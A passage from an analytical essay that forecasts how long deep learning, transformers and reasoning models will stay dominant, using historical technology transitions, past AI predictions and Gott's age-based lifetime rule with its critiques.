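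The gaps between the starts of AI's three eras, 4.7 and 7.3 years, look a little like those in the first rows of this table. The table shows that a very long gap can follow short early ones, but this does not mean that a long regime must follow in AI.

### The airspeed record

Some sequences stop advancing. The first official airspeed record, set in 1906, was 41 kilometres per hour. By April 1939 a piston-engined propeller aircraft had reached 755, so the record had doubled about every eight years. Piston-engined aircraft have hardly got faster since. One reached 855 kilometres per hour in 2017, a gain of 13% in 78 years.

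Jet aircraft took the official speed record in November 1945, at 976 kilometres per hour. The transition gap was six years by this measure, but the war had interrupted official attempts, and a German rocket aircraft had secretly passed 1,000 kilometres per hour in October 1941. Jets then raised the record more slowly, doubling it about every 17 years. In July 1976 an SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, reached 3,530 kilometres per hour. No crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has officially flown faster in the 50 years since.

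Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* interprets the speed record as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. It attributes the halt to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop the next generation. Other vehicles support this explanation. In 1967 the X-15, a crewed rocket plane dropped from a larger aircraft, flew at more than twice the SR-71's record speed. In 2004 an uncrewed test vehicle with an air-breathing engine reached 10,870 kilometres per hour. Engineers therefore knew how to fly faster, but nobody paid to develop a crewed aircraft that could take the record.

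The entry gaps don't include a halt like this, because a gap can be measured only after the next technology enters. Any average of completed gaps therefore leaves out the cases in which a successor took longest or never came.

### How much depends on the market

Sood and colleagues found that technologies in the same market tended to improve in similar ways. The similarity is clearest in the size of the improvements.

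| Market | Typical improvement | Average wait between improvements, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1.1 to 1.4 times | 3.6 to 19.7 |
| Car batteries | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 2.6 to 7.6 |
| Displays | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Printers | 1.8 to 2.5 times | 2.2 to 5.2 |
| Computer memory | 1.4 to 3.6 times | 1.3 to 10.8 |
| Data transfer | 6 to 12 times | 1.9 to 5.2 |

Every data-transfer technology improved in larger steps than any technology in the other five markets. The waits between steps overlap much more across markets, though the three longest were in lighting and computer memory.

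Entry gaps also differ by market, but less consistently. All four gaps in lighting are between 24 and 33 years, and both gaps in batteries are longer than any of the other 17, but the gaps in computer memory range from 0 to 45 years. The market accounts for about 47% of the variation in the gaps on a logarithmic scale. Six random groups of the same gaps would account for 28% on average, so the clustering could partly be luck.

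Research effort may explain some of the remaining differences. Sood and colleagues had no data on spending, so they counted a year in which a few inventors worked on a lamp the same as a year in which large companies competed to improve a network. AI is much more like the second case, which is a reason to expect shorter gaps than in lighting or batteries.

The median entry gap is 3 years in printers, 10 in data transfer, about 17 in displays and about 27 in lighting. The choice of market can therefore change a forecast more than any refinement of the arithmetic, so a forecaster using these figures must first decide which set of past cases AI resembles.

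## Has AI's own history run in ten-year regimes, and how did forecasts based on that fare?

AI's earlier methods are the most obvious cases to compare with deep learning. Whether they led for about ten years each depends heavily on how a historian groups them. One well-known history gives each decade since the 1950s its own leading technique, which would make deep learning overdue for replacement. On single tasks, though, the leading methods stayed ahead for anywhere from one year to nearly 30. Deep learning also still leads, despite warnings in 2019 and 2021 that its lead might soon end.

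### One technique per decade

The clearest use of the argument is in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an MIT Technology Review article by Karen Hao (2019). Hao took the abstract of every paper posted up to 18 November 2018 in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, and tracked which words became more or less common over the years.

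The largest of three shifts was a move away from knowledge-based systems, which apply rules written by people, completed by the early 2000s. Among the 100 most common words, those linked to these systems, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", declined the most in use, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose the most. From the early 2010s, neural networks pulled ahead of four other ways of learning from data. Reinforcement learning then began to spread, which Hao traces to AlphaGo's success at Go in 2015.

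Hao also looked back further than the data reach and named the technique that reigned in each decade.

| Period | Leading technique, according to Hao |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks, which link facts by probabilities |
| 2000s | Support vector machines, which find the widest boundary between categories |
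| 2010s | Neural networks again |

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different. Hao concluded that the deep learning era might soon end. Neither named a successor, and Hao reported that researchers disagreed about whether an older technique would return or a new one would appear.

Domingos also said that ideas compete in every decade, and that once in a while the whole field suddenly converges on one of them. This explanation of how the changes happen does not require one every ten years.

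### Do the decades hold up?

Hao acknowledged that the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993 and contains a fraction of the research done each year. The data therefore don't cover the first three periods in the table, and the evidence for the next two is weak. Hao writes that neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods were in "steady competition" throughout the 1990s and 2000s. A regime needs one leading family of methods, so these decades look more like the unsettled periods that Anderson and Tushman found in other industries. The vocabulary of knowledge-based systems also didn't fade until the early 2000s, long after their supposed decade had ended.

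Word counts measure how much attention a method gets, not whether it leads the field, since a researcher may mention a method only to compare it with a better one. The archive's AI section is also an uneven sample of the field, because researchers in computer vision, language and machine learning have their own sections. Attention also comes after results. Domingos recalled that in 2011 nobody would have believed that deep learning would soon be front-page news, so a forecaster counting papers that year would probably have missed the coming change.

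How the techniques are grouped matters even more. Knowledge-based systems are a symbolic approach, so the 1970s and 1980s could count as one regime. Bayesian networks and support vector machines are both statistical methods, so the 1990s and 2000s could count as another. Hao's list divides the 54 years between Frank Rosenblatt's design of an early neural network in 1958 and AlexNet's ImageNet win in 2012 into five completed regimes, which lasted 10.8 years on average. Merging the decades as above leaves three regimes, with an average of 18 years. Moving the boundaries between regimes changes neither average, because each is 54 years divided by the number of regimes. Adding the two averages to 2012 gives 2023 and 2030 as the years when deep learning would be replaced.

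As a timetable, the ten-year pattern has failed. Deep learning has led for nearly seven years of the 2020s, so no other technique can lead for most of the decade. But a forecaster could also treat the pattern as an average rate, with changes arriving at random. If they come once every L years on average, the chance that a regime survives another t years is:

chance of survival = e^(−t/L)

Hao's article appeared 7.9 years ago. A forecaster at the time would have given deep learning a 48% chance of still leading today using an L of 10.8 years, or a 65% chance using an L of 18 years. Deep learning's survival is therefore only slight evidence for the longer average and does not refute the shorter one.

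Hao's observation about reinforcement learning has held up better than the forecast. Reinforcement learning is now central to reasoning models, though it became part of deep learning instead of replacing it.

### How long methods led single tasks

Single tasks give a cleaner record, because researchers usually agree on how to measure progress on them. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models led for nearly three decades. These models treat speech as a chain of hidden states, such as parts of vowels and consonants, that each produce some sounds more often than others, and the program looks for the chain that best explains a recording. Researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University applied the method to speech in the 1970s. It was standard by the mid-1980s, and deep networks overtook it around 2012.

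Phrase-based translation programs learned from translated documents how people usually translate short runs of words, then assembled the most likely sentence. They were the leading approach from about 2003. Google Translate began replacing its phrase-based system with recurrent networks in 2016, and transformers beat recurrent networks at translation in 2017. In language modelling (predicting the next word), recurrent networks began to overtake simple counts of word sequences around 2010. They lost the lead to transformers in 2018, although some recent hybrid models use recurrence again.

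| Task | Method | Approximate lead | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Hidden Markov models | 1985 to 2012 | 27 |
| Translation | Phrase-based systems | 2003 to 2016 | 13 |
| Translation | Recurrent networks | 2016 to 2017 | 1 |
| Language modelling | Recurrent networks | 2010 to 2018 | 8 |

These dates could move by a few years, depending on whether one counts research results or products. The median lead is 10.5 years, close to Hao's decade, but four cases ranging from one to 27 years are little evidence of a ten-year rule.

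Recurrent networks gave way to another type of deep network, so their short leads are a better comparison for the transformer. Hidden Markov models and phrase-based systems gave way to deep learning itself, so their leads of 27 and 13 years are a closer comparison for deep learning as a whole. Deep learning has led for 14.2 years, which is already longer than phrase-based systems did and about half as long as hidden Markov models did.

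In all of these cases, the new method displaced the old one quickly, however long the old one had led. Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, recalls in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that nearly every speech recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing an improvement. In image recognition, companies widely adopted convolutional networks, a type of neural network that LeCun helped to invent, within months in 2013. LeCun may remember adoption as faster than it was, but the record in translation is similar.

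The university course slides *Attention & Transformers* give 2014 scores for English-to-French translation on BLEU, which compares a program's output with human translations. A phrase-based system scored 33.3 and an early neural system only about 17. Another neural system published that year scored 34.8, but only by combining five large networks. Google switched to neural translation two years later. Sasha Rush, a researcher who was maintaining translation software when the transformer arrived, said in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022) that it was useful for translation right away.

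Hidden Markov models declined more gradually than the table shows. Neural networks first took over matching sounds to states, while a hidden Markov model still joined the states into words. Systems without one spread only later in the 2010s. Neural systems therefore partly absorbed the older method, and a stricter count could add several years to the 27.

These cases suggest that deep learning's strong position in 2026 is only weak evidence that it will still lead in 2029. But a company could replace the speech software on a phone fairly cheaply. Replacing deep learning might be much more expensive, because so many chips and data centres now exist to run it.

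### Two forecasts based on deep learning's limits

Two publications from autumn 2021 based their warnings mainly on the limits of deep learning itself. One was *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021), from AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of researchers to assess the field every five years. The publication describes the history of AI as a pendulum swinging between general methods, which rely on computation, and specialised methods, into which experts build their own knowledge. General methods came first, in the 1960s and 1970s. Expert systems beat them in the 1980s, and deep learning brought general methods back in the 2010s.

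The panel thought another swing might be starting and that deep learning's dominance "may be coming to an end". Chips were no longer improving at their old pace, and the computation used in the largest training runs could not keep doubling every three and a half months. Many problems had too little data. Deep learning systems were also brittle, and changing a single pixel could make one classify a bus as a banana. The panel concluded that the next decade's greatest progress might come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logic.

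The pendulum was a weak reason to expect a change because it had swung only twice, about 30 years apart, and deep learning had led for just nine years. The limits were a better reason, but developers have found ways around several of them, and computing power for AI is still growing rapidly.

The neurosymbolic forecast runs until about 2031 and could come partly true if deep learning absorbs symbolic methods. A language model that writes a mathematical proof for a separate program to check already combines neural and symbolic approaches. Deep learning keeps its lead in such a system because the network devises the proof.

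*Mammoth AI report says era of deep learning may fade* (2021), a news article from within days of the panel's report, called the forecast premature. It argued that deep learning had become an industry, while earlier AI methods had been at the edge of computer science. Thinking Machines, a leading AI computer company of the 1980s, went bankrupt in 1994 after spending $125 million of its investors' money. By 2021, Nvidia was worth $539 billion and sold about $10 billion of chips a year for deep learning. Makers of all kinds of chips were adding circuits for matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a neural network.

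The article accepted that the panel's criticisms of deep learning might all be correct and still expected it to last. That forecast has done better than the panel's. The article also gives a reason to doubt that methods will keep changing as quickly as they did in Hao's list, since most of those methods never had an industry behind them. However, the investment does not protect deep learning from a successor that also relied on matrix multiplication, because such a successor could run on the same chips.

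In the other publication, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning’s Diminishing Returns*, estimated what further progress would cost. Statistical theory implies that making a model k times better takes at least k² times as much data. Deep networks also have more adjustable weights than examples to learn from, and this raises the computation needed to at least k⁴. Thompson and colleagues then collected results from more than 1,000 papers and found that the real requirement in image recognition had grown with at least the ninth power:

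computation needed ∝ k⁹

Halving the error rate therefore takes 2⁹, or about 500, times as much computation. This roughly matches the record of an image recognition network from 2018, which halved AlexNet's error rate with more than 1,000 times the computation. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase in computation, and the rest came from using more processors or running them for longer.

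Thompson and colleagues extended the trend and calculated that the best systems might reach a 5% error rate on ImageNet by 2025. Training such a system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They did not expect anyone to do this, and predicted that researchers would either find more efficient methods or make much slower progress. If deep learning could not adapt, they thought the field would probably go back to relying on experts' knowledge.

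A forecast that allows for both outcomes is hard to score. Researchers found more efficient methods, but companies also spent far more than the article's examples suggested they would. Thompson and colleagues presented the $4 million cost of training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as a sign of strain. Anthropic alone now spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing and infrastructure.

With the slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, halving a language model's avoidable error in predicting text takes about 1,700 times as much computation, an even worse rate than in image recognition. Developers kept paying because small reductions in this error came with abilities that customers wanted. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress on a fixed measure would be very expensive, but high costs were a poor sign that the regime was about to end.

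### LeCun's forecast of three to five years

In January 2025, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a forecast that will be easier to score. He told a town-hall meeting in Davos, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, that large language models had a "shelf life" of probably three to five years. Within five years, he said, nobody in their right mind would use them as the central component of an AI system. The forecast's deadline therefore falls between January 2028 and January 2030.

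LeCun argued that language models lack four abilities that intelligence requires: understanding the physical world, remembering things persistently, reasoning, and planning complex actions. Language is relatively easy to predict because there are only so many words, and a model can give each one a probability of coming next. It can't do the same for every possible next frame of a video, so LeCun thinks the method will not carry over to the physical world.

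He also compared the amount of data that models and children receive. A large language model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

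In four years, the child has received about as much data as the model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The calculation shows how much information text leaves out, but it counts raw bytes, and much of what a child sees is repetitive, while text is a summary of what people found worth recording.

LeCun based the dates on the timetable for his own research, not on the lifetimes of past technologies. He said that a new paradigm would arrive within three to five years if the plan succeeded. So even if his criticisms are correct, language models could keep their lead if the alternative is late.

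LeCun has since started a company to pursue the alternative. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and raised a reported $1 billion for the new company, AMI Labs. It is developing world models, which predict how an action would change a situation and can therefore be used to plan. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that LeCun dismissed the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence in an April talk. He was also cautious about his own approach, saying that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to it.

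LeCun held the same position in October 2026. In a talk in Seoul, reported in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that the next breakthrough will come from systems that understand the physical world. As evidence, he said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. But he also said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with his 2025 statement that they could not reason.

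LeCun answers that some of these systems are no longer pure language models. He told Manyika that they generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. If such systems still dominate in 2030, LeCun might say that pure language models have disappeared. Others could dispute this because his original wording was about the central component, which would still be a language model.

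His 2026 statements are also mostly about whether language models can reach human-level intelligence, which is a different question. Language models could fall short of that and still be the most useful AI systems in 2030. Just over a year before the earliest due date, language models remain at the centre of the leading systems.

If LeCun turns out to be right, language models would lose their lead, but deep learning may keep its own. His proposed design, JEPA, uses one neural network to turn an image or video into a simplified description and another to predict how that description will change. The versions his group at Meta published for images and video use transformers, so the transformer might stay in the lead too.

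### The wager on transformers

The public bet on transformers resolves in less than four weeks. Jonathan Frankle, a Harvard professor when Rush described the bet in 2022, wagered that transformers would keep their lead, and Rush took the other side. Manifold's play-money prediction market *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the terms. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model holds the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027.

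Rush explained his choice on the CS224U podcast in October 2022. He had been impressed by S4, a new design closer in spirit to a recurrent network. He had also prepared a talk on what had changed in transformers since 2017 and concluded that nothing important had. He hoped that a small lab might develop something radically different.

But Rush already expected to lose. Companies that train very large models must plan years ahead, so they avoid risky design changes. Chip makers also adapt their hardware to whatever works now, which makes alternatives harder to try. Rush called the wager a bet on the sociology of science as much as on the technology. If he is right, a design can keep its lead for years after a better one becomes possible, and its lifetime depends partly on how hard it is to switch.

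Forecasters have mostly favoured Frankle. The forecasting site Metaculus (2024) has a question about the same date. The table gives each site's probability that transformers will win.

| Date | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% | – |
| February 2025 | 90% | – |
| August 2025 | – | 56% |
| November 2025 | 98% | – |
| April 2026 | – | 64% |

The odds on the two sites differ by far more than the few months between the figures would explain. Only 19 people had forecast on Metaculus by November 2025, and traders on Manifold said they were unsure how the bet would treat hybrid models. One trader who had bet against transformers gave up because researchers seemed to be moving from new designs to better reinforcement learning. All of these odds predate July 2026, when the hybrid Kimi K3 became the strongest open model.

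The terms are open to interpretation. In 2022 Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model, which produces its output by gradually removing noise, would count if it consisted mostly of transformer parts, and said he would have to ask Frankle. A trader on Manifold later reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models and being told that they count as transformers if their experts are transformers. On that generous reading, a hybrid with some attention layers might count too.

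Earlier forecasts also favoured the transformer. Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, a market on whether a method without attention would take over by the end of 2024, resolved to no. Shortly before Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) closed, forecasters gave transformers a 94% chance of leading language modelling in December 2025.

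Frankle now looks very likely to win. Rush's best chance is a strict ruling that hybrids are not transformers. Even that might not be enough, because the bet covers most language benchmarks and the companies with the strongest closed models do not publish their designs. A win for Frankle would show that the transformer still led nine and a half years after its introduction, but it could lose that lead soon afterwards.

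## What does a regime's age alone say about the time it has left?

From a regime's age alone, we can only roughly estimate that it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. By this rule, deep learning has a 26% chance of losing its lead within five years, transformers 34% and reasoning models 69%. The rule fails badly for people, dogs and anything else with a well-known lifespan. It is easier to defend for AI methods because nobody knows their typical lifespan. However, other plausible assumptions put the five-year figure for deep learning anywhere from 14% to 45%.

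The rule comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls reasoning that the date of his summer holiday had nothing to do with the wall's history, so his visit had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the wall's life has passed and its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three-quarters has passed and its future is a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend there was a 50% chance the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

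### From a random moment to a probability

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) used the same reasoning to estimate how long humanity will last. Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in the solar system, and Gott assumed that an observer has no special place in time either.

Let a be a regime's age and T its total lifetime. If the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The regime ends within x more years if T is no more than a + x, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + x). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + x), so:

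chance of ending within x more years = x / (x + a)

The median remaining time equals the regime's current age, a. The regime has a 25% chance of ending within a further a/3 and a 75% chance of ending within a further 3a, which are the limits Gott used for the Berlin Wall. Leaving out 2.5% at each end gives a 95% range from a/39 to 39a.

| Era | Age in years | Chance of ending within five years | Years until the chance reaches 25% | Median years left | 95% range |
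|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 14.2 | 26% | 4.7 | 14.2 | 4 months to 554 years |
| Transformers | 9.5 | 34% | 3.2 | 9.5 | 3 months to 370 years |
| Reasoning models | 2.2 | 69% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3 weeks to 86 years |

The rule gives a different answer for each of the three eras because it uses only their ages, which differ. The answers are consistent with each other. An era inside another is always younger, so the rule gives it a higher chance of ending soon. It should have a higher chance if the end of the outer era would end the inner one too.

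The end of deep learning would also end the transformer era, though, so a 26% chance for deep learning and a 34% chance for transformers imply that if transformers lose their lead within five years, deep learning has about a 75% chance of losing its lead too. That looks much too high, because the transformer itself replaced another kind of deep network, and LeCun's proposed successor to language models is also built from neural networks. A forecaster should therefore raise the transformer figure, lower the deep learning figure, or do both.

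The answers also depend on the starting date. If the transformer era began with ChatGPT, it is four years old and has a 56% chance of ending within five years. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, an online essay about this kind of forecast, treats the definition problem as a shallow criticism because a forecaster can fix it by stating exactly what the prediction is about. Doing so makes the forecast possible to score, but the forecaster must still decide which date to use.

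### Alexander's two forecasts

Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI twice in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is a reply to people who expect AI progress to flatten soon. Alexander dates the present scaling trend to 2019, so the rule gives it a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is a reply to people who think that human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. By its dates, the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning 16, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years for the transformer and 16 for deep learning. But there is a 25% chance that transformers will have a successor within three years, and the same chance that deep learning will have one within about five.

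Alexander uses the rule in one essay to argue that a trend will probably last and in the other to argue that a new paradigm could come soon. The two arguments differ mostly in emphasis. Under the rule, there is a 30% chance that the scaling trend will end within three years and a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer will appear in that time. Anyone who thinks a new paradigm is likely enough to plan for should take the end of the trend at least as seriously.

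Both forecasts can come true, because a trend in performance can outlast the method that produced it. Alexander expects this, with only a few months of confusion between methods. The forecasts conflict if a new method tends to break the trend, as happened when jets raised the airspeed record more slowly than propeller aircraft had. Both forecasts would fail if transformers stopped improving with no successor in sight.

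Alexander considers whether the next paradigm will be harder to find because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. But Alexander thinks the number of AI researchers has grown so fast that the next advance should come sooner than the rule predicts. This amounts to measuring age in research effort instead of years.

The name Alexander uses for the rule, Lindy's law, covers two different rules. The name goes back to a 1964 anecdote by Albert Goldman, in which regulars at Lindy's delicatessen predict how long comedians' careers will last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed it in 1982 for a statistical rule. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains that Mandelbrot's version makes the *average* remaining time equal to the age, while Gott's reasoning makes the *median* equal to it. Both can't be true. With Gott's median, the average is infinite, because extremely long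 lifetimes are not rare enough to keep it down. With Mandelbrot's average, the chance of surviving x more years is the square of Gott's:

chance of survival = (a / (a + x))²

Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has, but the 22% comes from the version of the rule that uses the median. Mandelbrot's version, which uses the average, would give the scaling trend a 40% chance of ending within two years.

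### How the rule would have done in 2019

When Hao suggested in January 2019 that the deep learning era might soon end, the era was 6.3 years old. Under the rule, it had a 44% chance of lasting until today (6.3 divided by its current age of 14.2), and its median end date was about May 2025. The era has lasted a year and a half past that date, which is unsurprising given the 44% chance.

The result for transformers is worse. They were 1.6 years old in January 2019, and the rule gave them only a 17% chance of still leading now. But this test isn't quite fair, because we picked transformers knowing that they succeeded. A forecaster in 2019 could have applied the rule to many other methods of the same age, most of which never became the leading method.

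Gott ran a larger test on the 44 plays and musicals that were running on and off Broadway the day the 1993 paper appeared. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within the 95% range. *The Will Rogers Follies* had run for 757 days and lasted another 101, while *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had run for 24 days and lasted another 765. Gott later checked the 313 world leaders in power on that same day in 1993 and found 94.55% within the range, with one case undecided.

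These tests are weaker evidence for the rule than they seem. The upper end of the range is more than 1,500 times the lower end, so a forecast can succeed without being very useful. Ord also shows that, for any set of lifetimes, estimates made evenly throughout each life will be too short as often as they are too long. For example, hidden Markov models led speech recognition for about 27 years. The rule would have predicted one more year after the first year, and 26 more after the 26th. Forecasts made throughout the period would have been wrong by 13.5 years on average, even though the errors balanced out. The rule would also pass this kind of test on human lifetimes, although it predicts that children will die young and that 80-year-olds will live to 160.

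### Does knowing the age help?

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the example of a stranger celebrating a 50th birthday. By Gott's rule, the stranger has a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

In a sequel with the same main title, Caves (2008) locates the error in the step from an unknown age to a known one. Before we learn a regime's age, we can reasonably suppose that we are equally likely to be in the first half of its life or the second. Once we know the age, we should look only at cases that reached that age. If S(t) is the share of cases that last at least t years, then:

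chance of lasting x more years = S(a + x) / S(a)

For a 12-year-old dog, this is the share of dogs that reach 24 divided by the share that reach 12, which is practically zero. Caves found six dogs over the age of ten. For each one, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule, Gott could expect to make $3,000. He declined, saying the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from Caves' full list of 24, young and old. By 2008 all six dogs were dead.

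Caves' formula matches the age rule only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t. Half as many cases then last 20 years as last ten, and half as many last 40 as last 20, so no lifetime is typical. Caves therefore accepts the rule when a forecaster can identify no relevant time scale, but thinks this is rare for human institutions. In baseball, players' careers and changes of ownership make a 99-year wait for a title much less likely than the rule implies. AI also has possible time scales, such as the years companies need to plan a very large model, but it isn't obvious how to estimate a regime's lifetime from any of them.

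In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006) defend a weaker claim than Gott's, that a greater age is often evidence of a longer future even when his exact percentages are wrong. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds two of them spouting, one for the past few minutes and the other for years. The visitor would hardly be surprised if the newer one stopped at that moment, but catching the end of the older one would be a remarkable coincidence.

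Monton had earlier objected, with Roush in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), that Gott assumes without justification that humanity will not last forever. This objection matters less for AI methods, since a forecaster can set aside the possibility that deep learning will lead forever.

The remaining dispute with Caves is whether to assume ignorance about the lifetimes of *current* regimes or of all regimes, past and future. Current regimes are not a fair sample of all regimes, because long-lived ones are more likely to be running when someone looks. Gott's rule follows if we treat every order of magnitude as equally likely for the lifetimes of current regimes, but not if we do so for all regimes. Monton and Kierland think either choice is rational, so the rule is a reasonable starting point but not a logically required one.

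### A derivation without the random moment

Ord offers a better reason to use the rule for AI. Suppose that a regime has a constant risk of ending, at a rate of k per year, but that nobody knows k. If we knew it, the regime's age would be irrelevant, as in the survival formula that we applied to Hao's decades. If k could equally well be anything from zero to some maximum K, the chance of lasting t years is an average over all the possible risks:

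average chance of survival = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

After a long enough time this is close to 1/(Kt), and the chance of surviving from age a to age a + x becomes a/(a + x), as in Gott's rule. This chance rises with age not because the regime gets stronger, but because its survival is evidence that the risk was low all along, since a high risk would probably have ended it already.

If the maximum rate is 0.5, or one ending every two years on average, the chance of ending within five years is 26% for deep learning and 34% for transformers, the same as before. For reasoning models it is 55% instead of 69%, because two years of survival does little to rule out higher rates, so excluding them lowers the estimate.

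The match depends on allowing k, the yearly rate of ending, to be very close to zero. With thousands of researchers looking for something better, perhaps every method has more than a tiny risk of being displaced. If k is at least 0.05, or an average of one ending every 20 years, deep learning's chance of ending within five years rises from 26% to 42%.

### When people choose to ask

People don't pick random moments to ask how long a regime will last. *A grim reckoning* warns readers not to apply the formula at a friend's wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. The online essay *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, written in about 2015, gave strong AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2080, because AI research was then 65 years old. Among the possible flaws it listed was that the question wasn't being asked at a random moment.

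Monton and Kierland reply that a special moment is a problem only if it tends to fall at a particular stage of the lifetime. Suppose a park ranger takes a visitor to see a geyser spout purple water, which happens once in each eruption. If the visitor has no idea whether this usually happens early or late, how long the eruption has lasted so far is just as informative as it would otherwise be. This doesn't hold if a tour bus brings visitors to see an eruption start, because they would see the first few minutes however long the eruption lasted.

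Forecasts about reasoning models are closer to the bus tour. People ask about the newest era because it is new. Deep learning was the newest of the three eras for 4.7 years but has lasted 14.2, and transformers were the newest for 7.3 of their 9.5 years so far. Anyone who asked about either era while it was the newest was asking in the earlier part of its life. The 69% for reasoning models is therefore probably too high. This bias doesn't affect Alexander's forecasts of the wait for the next advance, because a new advance would end the wait even if the older methods remained in use.

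The bias can also run the other way. Doubts about a method may be most common when its progress is slowing, and a technology may attract the most interest shortly before it declines. For deep learning as a whole, which people have both praised and dismissed throughout its life, neither bias is obviously stronger.

### Methods that wear out

Nassim Taleb, who popularised the Lindy effect, limits it to things that don't perish, such as books and ideas. Deep learning doesn't physically decay, but its risk of ending might still grow each year if researchers use up its best ideas.

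Ord finds that the effect persists even when a regime's risk of ending rises with age. Suppose the risk rises in proportion to age, so that a regime is twice as likely to end in the coming year at 20 as it was at ten, but nobody knows how high the risk was to begin with. A longer past still predicts a longer future, because each additional year of survival is evidence that the risk started low. The chance of survival eventually follows the same squared formula as in Mandelbrot's version. The effect disappears only when the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people late in life.

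Taleb has also proposed a process in which a thing's strength drifts up and down at random until it falls below some minimum. Something that has lasted a long time has probably drifted well above the minimum. In this model, its chance of surviving x more years is the square root of the chance under Gott's rule, and its median remaining time is three times its age.

| Assumption | Median time left | Deep learning ends within five years | Transformers | Reasoning models |
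|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength drifts at random | 3 × age | 14% | 19% | 45% |
| Age rule | 1 × age | 26% | 34% | 69% |
| Risk rises in proportion to age | 0.4 × age | 45% | 57% | 91% |

We can't tell from a regime's age which row is right. Hybrid models could support either the first row or the last, since they show both that researchers are looking beyond pure attention and that the transformer can incorporate what they find.

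### Trends and known limits

Gott's derivation requires only that something have a beginning and an end. In an online discussion of the Astral Codex Ten essay on flattening curves, one commenter objected that the rule shouldn't apply to a trend because a trend is not a static object, but Gott himself applied it to the human spaceflight programme. In 1993, other researchers applied it to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. Their 95% range for its remaining time in power was 4.3 months to 546 years, and it lost power within four years.

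The objection is stronger when applied to what counts as the end. A play closes on a known date, but if AI progress slowed by a third, people could disagree about whether the trend had ended. Alexander admits he does not know what the distribution behind the 22% would mean for AI.

A growing trend also needs more inputs every year, whereas a play can run for decades in the same theatre. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI, and the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If the total grew at that rate for seven years, the median the rule gives, it would pass $160 trillion a quarter, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Fourfold annual growth almost certainly can't last that long, though AI could keep improving with slower growth in spending.

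Known limits should therefore override the rule. Monton and Kierland, who defend it, agree that someone who knows when a class is due to finish has no reason to predict the end from the class's age. They suggest building an upper bound into the calculation. If deep learning could not lead for more than another 20 years, its chance of ending within five would rise from 26% to 45%.

Alexander also says the best forecast comes from understanding the process, as an engineer and an economist together could have done for the airspeed record. But people often see limits too early. United Nations projections repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and forecasts repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stall. Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such warnings are right. Still, they are a good reason why anyone who claims that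 deep learning is close to its limit needs to explain what the limit is and when it will start to matter.

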